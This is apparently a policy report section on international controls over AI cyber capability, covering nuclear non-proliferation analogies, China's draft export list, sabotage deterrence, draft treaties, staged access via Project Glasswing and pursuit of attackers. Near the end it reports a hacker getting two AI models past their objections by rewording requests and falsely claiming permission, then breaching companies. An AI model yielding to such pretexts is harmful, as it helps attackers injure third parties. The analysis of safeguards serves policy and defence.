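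Compliance also depended on what a country expected of its neighbours. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of scholarly reviews, the historian Hal Brands points out that governments give up the bomb more readily if they expect the great powers to stop their rivals from getting one. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the spread of nuclear weapons as many separate prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. In the model, the superpowers use threats and bribes to change the rivals' incentives, and punish the few holdouts that would cost too much to win over.

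The superpowers colluded to share the cost of enforcement and because each feared that the other would take advantage if it enforced alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that enforcing costs a power 4 units. If both powers enforce, each gets a benefit worth 6. If only one does, each gets a benefit worth only 3, and the rival also takes 2 units of business or influence from the enforcer.

| What the two powers do | Gain to A | Gain to B |
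|---|---|---|
| Both enforce | 2 | 2 |
| Only A enforces | −3 | 5 |
| Only B enforces | 5 | −3 |
| Neither enforces | 0 | 0 |

In a single round, each power does better by leaving the work to the other, so neither enforces. Repeated dealings can change that. A power that cheats gains 5 once and then nothing, if its rival stops cooperating for good. A power that keeps enforcing gains 2 in every round. If *d* is the value today of one unit in the next round, cooperation pays when

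2 / (1 − d) ≥ 5, which means d ≥ 0.6

Both powers therefore have to care a good deal about the future.

Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' interest in non-proliferation to the early spread of nuclear weapons, which disrupted their alliances. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later. China was already quarrelling with the Soviet Union when it tested its first bomb in 1964.

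Coe and Vaynman document collusion in negotiating and enforcing the treaty. They also find support in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. The superpowers cooperated in this way in 1977, when Soviet satellites spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Moscow told Washington, and Western governments pressed South Africa until it abandoned the preparations.

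The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another of the reviewers, thinks the theory neglects wider causes. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. He also argues that the superpowers agreed only once the Soviet Union reached strategic parity and each side could destroy the other. They still enforced the rules selectively. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being". The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that renewed rivalry is now eroding the system their cooperation supported.

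### How well does AI fit?

AI meets one of the theory's conditions better than nuclear weapons did. Kyle Chan notes in Brookings' collection that American and Chinese labs develop the vast majority of the best models, and that the most powerful computing clusters are in those two countries. If both governments agreed on a limit, they would at first have few other developers to coerce.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team that drafted the treaty to halt work on superintelligence. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses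 about advanced AI in general, but they suggest that adding China would gain far more time than any other single step.

The main difference from the nuclear case is that companies publish AI models for anyone to use, whereas neither superpower gave away its bombs. The most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a joint limit would have to start with China restraining its own industry. American companies also publish open-weight models and would face the same demand for restraint.

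The bargain for everyone else would also be harder to design than it was for nuclear weapons. A neighbour's restraint would protect a country less, because criminals anywhere can still attack it with a model they have already downloaded. A country that gives up offensive AI would probably want something more useful in return, such as early access to the best defensive models or help repairing its software.

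Nuti's point about parity is also discouraging. The United States leads by months and may hope to stay ahead, so it has reason to resist a freeze that lets China catch up. In terms of the example above, a government that expects to win the race soon puts little value on later rounds. But AI companies release models every few months, and everyone can see when they publish the weights, so each government would quickly learn whether the other was keeping its word.

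### China's draft export controls

China proposed restrictions of its own on 16 October 2026, when it published a plan to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted technology exports. China's commerce and science ministries jointly issued the official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Xinhua published the commerce ministry's explanation in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

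| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Exporting AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code | Banned |
| Exporting technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Needs a licence |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, granted almost as soon as the exporter files |
| Exporting technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not controlled |
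| Installing a restricted model locally abroad | Needs a licence, automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own overseas cloud |
| Offering a restricted model through an API, app or website | Not controlled |

The ministry said that attackers could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. It also said that non-state actors or malicious entities who obtained the technology could endanger the security of both China and humanity. China's stated motives are close to the shared interest that Coe and Vaynman's theory requires.

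The draft would do little about the supply that worries American officials. An automatic licence presumably cannot override an outright ban, so a company could not publish a purpose-built malware generator. But after a filing, it could still publish a general programming model that can also write exploits. China would therefore be strictest about specialised tools and most lenient about online publication, which is how foreigners get Chinese models. The American order of June 2026 restricted hosted access, which China proposes to leave unrestricted.

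Even an automatic licence could prove useful later, because it would give the ministry a record of releases and a procedure it could choose to slow down. The ministry has also promised to adjust the list as technology develops, although it described this as a way to remove outdated items.

Public comment closed on 15 November, and no final list appeared to be in force by early December. Until one takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must name the recipient, the destination and the intended use.

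### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Official talks have produced few public results. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have made no comparable commitment to keep offensive AI from third countries, and they have since quarrelled over chips, distillation and sanctions. In its October statement, the Chinese commerce ministry supported dialogue, based on equality and mutual respect, on the spread of AI and the risk of losing control of it.

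Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts since October 2019. Chan suggests that the two countries adopt common safety guidelines for models and share examples of the prompts and patterns that attackers use. He also proposes an emergency hotline. If a criminal group attacked an American power company and made the attack look Chinese, officials could use the line to clear up the mistake before either side retaliated.

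Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, thinks such cooperation could work if it begins with specific dangers and small steps. He opposes "technological exclusion" and wants the two powers to help developing countries build their own capacity to manage AI. Michael O'Hanlon, an American participant, is less hopeful because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that made nuclear arms control easier. He expects efforts to fail unless the major powers act with a shared purpose. None of these measures would compel outsiders, but if the two governments cannot run a hotline, they are unlikely to manage joint sanctions.

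### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way for rival states to restrain one another without an agreement, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would expect this and so would not try.

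Rivals would respond first by spying on the AI project, then by covertly interfering with the model's training. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. The paper argues that AI projects are vulnerable enough to make these threats believable.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services can probably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. Yet important ideas can come from small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide.

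Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that rivals can learn a lot by spying on large projects, and that inspections could reveal more. Scher's analysis partly supports them, because researchers usually need much more computing power to prove that an idea works at full scale. A state might therefore miss the discovery but notice the project that uses it.

Another objection is that sabotage could start a war. A government might mistake ordinary AI training for a bid for dominance, or answer a cyberattack with missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, and that they build data centres away from cities. Clear warnings would reduce misunderstandings, but they would not restrain a government that believes its survival depends on finishing the project.

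Attribution is also difficult. When a training run fails, its engineers may not know whether a rival, an insider or a software bug caused it. Covert sabotage lowers the risk of retaliation, but it is a weak warning because the victim may not realise it was attacked. A third country could sabotage one power and let it blame the other. Publishing the likely steps in advance makes the threat clearer, but does not establish who caused a particular failure.

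This kind of deterrence is poorly suited to cyber capability because a developer can add much of it in post-training, without starting a vast new project that a rival could spot. For criminals and other small actors, the proposal is instead to keep chips and model weights out of their hands. Past strikes and sabotage against nuclear programmes also show that attacks can delay a programme while strengthening the target's resolve.

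### A treaty with powers against outsiders

The draft by Scher and colleagues would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 required. The coalition would first deny chips to outsiders, then apply economic pressure, and finally use force.

Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Article V gives each member 120 days to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility, and Article VII provides for continuous checks on how owners use the chips. A country that accepts this supervision can keep its chips and buy more, which is meant to reward joining.

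Under Article VI, officials would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Outsiders would also need special authorisation to buy other advanced chips, a category broad enough to include the processors in ordinary phones. They could still rent chips in member countries under supervision, although the drafters suggest members could end this too.

Article XII covers what members may do if an outsider continues activity the treaty restricts. Except in an emergency, members first try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The member must have credible evidence, act proportionately, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat has ended. It may not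 use the treaty as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

Under Article II, any unauthorised development above the treaty's limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. A country outside the treaty that trained an ordinary chatbot on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 could therefore become a target of force. The members' promises to one another would not remove that country's protection under the UN Charter.

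The treaty would also be weakest against its two leaders, the United States and China. They are the initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either could block a finding that it had broken the rules. Only fear of the other's response would then hold that country to the agreement.

### Which clauses would help with cyber capability?

These powers are meant to prevent human extinction, but a government that only wants to keep exploit-writing models from spreading could adopt some of them without the rest.

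| Provision | Use for a limit on cyber capability |
|---|---|
| Refusing chips to outsiders (Article VI) | Could delay new models but not remove published ones |
| Cutting outsiders' access to rented chips and hosted models (notes to Article VI) | Would directly affect suspected attackers and developers |
| Capping further training of existing models (Article IV) | Could slow the conversion of programming models into hacking tools |
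| Testing new models (Article XIII) | Could reveal dangerous cyber abilities before release |
| A US-China promise of "No First Use" of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (Appendix C) | Would restrain two governments but not the spread of the capability |
| Moving chips to monitored sites and restricting research (Articles V and VIII) | Much broader than necessary |
| Protective Actions (Article XII) | Force would be very hard to justify |

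Testing is probably the most useful provision to borrow. The treaty's technical body could test models that members train within its limits, and use the results to revise those limits. A narrower agreement could require developers to submit models for cyber tests before publishing the weights, and to delay publication if a model exceeded an agreed level of danger. Outsiders would still escape the tests unless members made access to chips or markets conditional on testing.

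The cap on further training is less reliable. For models that exist when the treaty takes effect, the cap is 10²³ operations. An owner may keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s outside the monitored sites. By the paper's figures, a cluster of that size can perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days, so it would reach the cap in about 73 days. A patient developer could do a lot of post-training on it in secret, although it would have to report any run above 10²² operations.

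### Chips in exchange for regulation

The Secure Chips Agreement, one of four institutions Haydn Belfield proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would require less of countries. They could keep developing advanced AI if they regulated it and an international agency certified their rules. Countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA supports civilian nuclear technology.

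Belfield would build the system gradually from existing export controls. Each advanced chip would first get a unique identity and a registry entry. Officials would then track changes of ownership and conduct random audits, and manufacturers would later add security features to the chips. The agreement would reinforce the agency's wider safeguards only after these steps.

Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on full inspections, the proposal would put most pressure on countries that depend on imports. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large clusters. For cyber capability, the certified rules would also have to cover publishing model weights, because a fully certified country could otherwise supply models to everyone else.

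Both plans would deny chips to outsiders, but the superintelligence treaty can escalate to force, while the Secure Chips Agreement relies on denying chips. The agreement would therefore be easier to join, but also to defy.

### When an outsider catches up

A coalition that cannot stop outsiders may have to let its members leave quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty among China and the NATO countries that limits the computing used to train a model. A country outside the treaty then buys enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could resume development before the outsider overtook them.

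Scher and colleagues would require members to give 12 months' notice before leaving. A departing member would also have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and would remain open to attack if it later worked on superintelligence. These terms discourage leaving but could also discourage joining. They make sense only if members trust the coalition to deal with outsiders. Finke assumes the coalition may be unable to do that, so he gives members a way out, which makes the coalition easier to break up.

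### The case for acting alone

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore them. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They put the chance of a treaty limiting advanced AI work in autocratic states at "essentially zero".

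They also doubt that inspectors could verify a treaty, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without changing anything an inspector could count. They think the only approach likely to work is for the United States to deny China and its allies as much as it can, and to press its own allies to do the same. They say that Claude largely wrote the section containing this recommendation and that they edited it.

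If the United States acts alone, it can start at once and doesn't need to trust China. But Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how customers in China used cloud services to get around American restrictions. They cite estimates that control over the main chokepoints will lose half its force in five to ten years, and they expect it to take ten only if enforcement improves. China's government also has powers that the United States lacks over a Chinese company about to publish a model.

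The risk of cheating depends on what China promises. A secret training project might escape inspectors for a long time, so Dodge and Hochberg's objection is strong against a ban on development. It is weaker against a promise to test models and delay their publication, because other governments could see an early release the same day. China might refuse to promise this, since free models win its companies users abroad. If it did, it might still let a state agency use a model that its companies were holding back from the public.

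Other countries would have their own objections to an arrangement between the two leading powers. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the United States and China can amend the rules by agreement, while other members can only recommend changes. India has long rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it gives five countries rights that it denies the rest. Governments could make the same objection to a limit that leaves the United States and China with the most capable hacking models. If enough of them refused, the two powers would have to coerce many countries instead of a few, which Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts they could not sustain.

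Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They wrote that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI, so they suggest starting with information sharing, joint declarations and research on verification. An agreement on cyber capability would require less, but the danger is less frightening, and each government gains something from being able to attack. China's draft suggests that China might support limits on criminals' access to specialised tools, but China has shown much less interest in stopping its companies from publishing general models.

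## Are controls worth having without enforcement against outsiders?

A control that delays outsiders for a few months can succeed without any enforcement against them, provided defenders use that time to repair their systems. The repairs still work after attackers obtain a better model, and they don't require a foreign government's consent. This is the strongest argument against the need for enforcement. Anthropic has been testing this approach since April 2026 through Project Glasswing.

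### Who got the model early

*Staged access* means giving a capable model to defenders before the public can use it. Anthropic began doing this with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Many of them write software that other organisations depend on, so one fix can protect many users.

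In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a downloadable model that was nearly comparable.

Anthropic reorganised the scheme into three tiers in October. Todd explains in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the broadest tier accepts regional hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised test attacks. The narrowest is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

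Anthropic tested the boundaries between tiers with 50 simulated multi-stage attacks. The broadest tier's safeguards blocked 46 of them. The middle tier's safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. A foreign intelligence service that got into the middle tier under a false identity would therefore have the model's full attacking ability, so keeping that ability from such a service depends largely on how well Anthropic checks applicants.

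### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In a later survey, partners reported a total of 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them serious. Only some partners answered, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had fixed.

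The record is clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the totals up to 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
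| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The share of real flaws fixed is somewhat higher, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and some of those must be false alarms. In May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 reported serious flaws, Anthropic explained that most had had little time to respond, but that explanation is much weaker five months later.

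Patching is limited by the number of people available to check reports and fix flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic could not check its own findings fast enough either. In October, it offered to scan projects and send them the results directly, which moves the checking to the maintainers (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

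Those curl figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), whose author, Patrick Garrity, has tracked the project since it began. Garrity counts only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic logs individual flaws. That count is probably too low, since he also found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The security specialist Bruce Schneier was just as critical of the May results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

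Both critics are right about open-source software, but the public record leaves out much of the project, including whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Large companies seem to be repairing far more flaws than before. Microsoft's September update fixed about 972, a record (Schneier, 2026, *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*). Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious flaws published by 21 major software organisations in July, five times the highest monthly total before Mythos, though part of the rise may come from more people looking. The head start has probably helped users of commercial software much more than users of programs that volunteers maintain.

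### From a fix to a protected computer

A fix protects nobody until users install it. The best evidence on installation is Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which looked at how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that attackers were known to be using. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that in 2025 these organisations fully repaired 26 percent of the flaws, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. These figures predate Mythos, and the flood of new fixes may since have made them worse.

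The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with data. Its own article, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), reports that 35 percent of cases were still open after four weeks and that 9 percent, or about 47 million, had no prospect of being repaired soon. Yet the median case took only nine days to close. The difference from Verizon's 43 days is probably because organisations update most of their computers quickly and leave a few for much later. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can keep up. Qualys sells such tools, but staff do seem to be at their limit, since organisations closed more cases than ever and still fell behind.

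Writing a fix takes two weeks and installing it takes 43 days, or about two months in total. This total is rough because it combines an average with a median from a different set of flaws, but it is well within the half-year by which open-weight models trail closed ones. The head start is therefore long enough for a typical flaw once somebody starts work on it. The remaining problems are flaws that wait months for review and computers that nobody updates. Enforcement could give reviewers more time to clear the backlog, but paying more reviewers could also help clear it, without a dispute with another government.

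Defenders have less and less time to patch flaws, for two reasons. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Different models also increasingly find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this overlap as the reason for cutting the period before the company publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for flaws in infrastructure or technical standards, which often take longer to repair.

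Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch is available. That average covers only the flaws attackers used, which are a small minority of all flaws.

Developers outside the controls can also stage access to their models. Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 in controlled environments before releasing its weights. That is about enough time to write a fix, but far too little to get it installed. If Z.ai waited two months next time, that would help defenders more than many of the penalties governments have considered.

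### Preparing for models that everyone has

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues (2024) call this kind of preparation "adaptation", meaning reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. People can adapt by making harmful use less likely, defending against it when it happens, and repairing the damage afterwards. A hospital facing ransomware, for example, might use stronger logins, software that isolates an infected computer, and backups that the attacker cannot reach.

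Uren wants governments to plan for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer. He thinks they should spend less effort on export bans and safeguards for leading models, and more on securing public and private networks. Some of the most useful measures are old. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, detailed logs and two-factor authentication because they help even when a patch arrives late.

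One objection is that some attacks may continue to take fewer resources than the defence against them. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the situation to an economy where prices rise but output does not, because reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to repair them has not grown. The backlog has already led cURL to close its programme for receiving such reports.

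Attackers also need only one way in. Suppose that a company has 200 computers and that each has a 99 percent chance of being up to date. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 200 are up to date is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent

To have a 90 percent chance that all 200 computers resist attack, the company would have to raise each computer's chance to about 99.95 percent. An attacker with an automated tool can try all 200 cheaply. This calculation overstates the danger somewhat, since a well-designed network stops an intruder on one computer from reaching the rest.

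So far, the surge in known flaws has not produced a matching surge in attacks on them. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Todd reports that in the first half of 2026 attackers used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered by AI, roughly the usual rate. These counts include only detected attacks, and the flaws that defenders found and published may not be the ones a skilled attacker would choose.

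Better defences do not stop foreign developers from building and publishing what they like. They are least useful against an intelligence service that has stolen a leading model or keeps its own stock of undisclosed flaws. They also leave organisations that rarely update their systems exposed to criminals, and many of these organisations are in countries with few security specialists.

### Rewards for countries that adopt controls

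Governments could also reward outsiders for cooperating, with early access to the best defensive models, help with repairing software, or computing power. The United States has done this before, for example by giving neutral countries easier access to its technology during the Cold War. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but their governments did not have to restrict anything, so the project is not yet a reward of this kind.

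A reward can work without a penalty if it is worth more than the country gives up, but keeping the country honest is harder. Suppose a country receives help worth 5 units a month and gives up 3 units a month by keeping its promise (these figures are invented). If it complies, it gains a net 2 units a month, or 48 over two years. If it secretly breaks the promise, it gains the full 5 units a month until the others notice and stop the help. If they take ten months or more to notice, it gains at least 50 units, more than it would by complying for two years.

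Suppose the others also impose a penalty of 3 units for each month that remains after they notice. A country then gains by cheating only if they take longer than 15 months to notice. The penalty also brings in some countries that the reward alone could not. A country that would lose 7 units a month by complying would refuse a reward of 5, but it would accept if refusing also meant a penalty of 3.

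Detection matters as much as the size of the reward. A reward alone could be enough to secure a promise to delay publication, because everyone can check whether it is kept, but a promise not to develop the capability would also need a penalty or close inspection.

Rewarding a country with chips adds to what it could do if it changed its mind, whereas a supplier can switch off rented computing. Access to a model carries a similar risk to chips, but Anthropic's broadest tier offers most of the defensive help with little of the ability to attack.

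Help with security is the safest reward to offer, but it gives the donor little leverage. Withdrawing it would expose hospitals and power stations, including some that the donor's own companies depend on, and criminals could use the computers there to attack other countries. There is also a good case for giving this help to everyone, but then nobody would need to adopt a control to get it. Rewards can also backfire, as the ozone fund found with China's halon plants. A company that received computing power for delaying one release would have a reason to announce another.

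Past experience suggests that rewards alone are enough only for countries with little interest in the capability, since even the offer to Cold War neutrals carried an unspoken threat. Rewards appeal least to governments that want offensive AI for espionage or war, or that already have a capable industry, and they do not apply to criminals.

### Pursuing attackers whatever model they used

A government can act against people who attack with foreign models rather than against the models themselves. If the attacker is abroad, this is still action against an outsider, but it enforces laws against hacking, which most countries have, and does not depend on anyone accepting controls on AI.

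Uren describes a case from June 2026 in which a hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Over more than 1,000 sessions, the models objected only ten times in total, and he got round those objections by rewording his requests and insisting that he had permission. Uren thinks an open-weight model on the hacker's own computer would have worked equally well. Investigators learned his name and that he lived in Addis Ababa because he had edited his CV on a server he was using for the attacks. Restricting models did little to stop him, but his carelessness gave the police what they needed to look for him, and a more careful attacker would have given them less.

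Seizing infrastructure can disrupt many criminals at once. Operation Endgame, a joint campaign by police forces in several countries, has gone after the services that spread malware since 2024. In June 2026 it took down 106 servers and domains belonging to the SocGholish network, and Dutch police cleaned 14,971 infected websites. The effects of earlier raids were often short:

| Service | How long it stayed away |
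|---|---|
| SystemBC | Up to three months |
| Bumblebee | About five months |
| DanaBot | Up to six months |

Police hit Bumblebee again in May 2025, a year after the first raid. It had been out of action for about five of those twelve months. Repeated raids can therefore keep a service down for a good part of the time, but police have to keep carrying them out. Uren compares this to mowing a lawn. He also cites research by the security company Proofpoint, which found that criminals had to spend time rebuilding their attacks around new tools and became more suspicious of one another. AI may shorten these interruptions, because agents can already rebuild malware automatically, as they did in the 2026 attacks on Ukraine.

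Governments can follow a raid with prosecution and sanctions. In February 2024 British, American and other police seized the servers of LockBit, then one of the most active ransomware groups. The group had a new site within days. In May the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Dmitry Khoroshev, the Russian they named as its leader, and American prosecutors charged him. Britain's National Crime Agency reported that the group's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 percent since the raid. But Russia does not extradite its citizens, and LockBit released a new version of its ransomware in September 2025.

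Sanctions on a criminal group can also make it illegal for victims to pay. Payments have become less common, and 69 percent of victims in Verizon's study said they had not paid, but better backups may explain the decline just as well. Ransomware rose from 44 to 48 percent of all breaches, so lower takings have not driven the criminals out of business.

Pursuing attackers does nothing about a developer that publishes a model but attacks no one. It also does little to stop a state's own hackers, or criminals whose government protects them. But officials can still remove these attackers' tools from computers in their own country. In June 2026 a Canadian court allowed the country's intelligence service to delete a network of malware from home routers and other devices, which required no help from whichever government was sheltering its operators.
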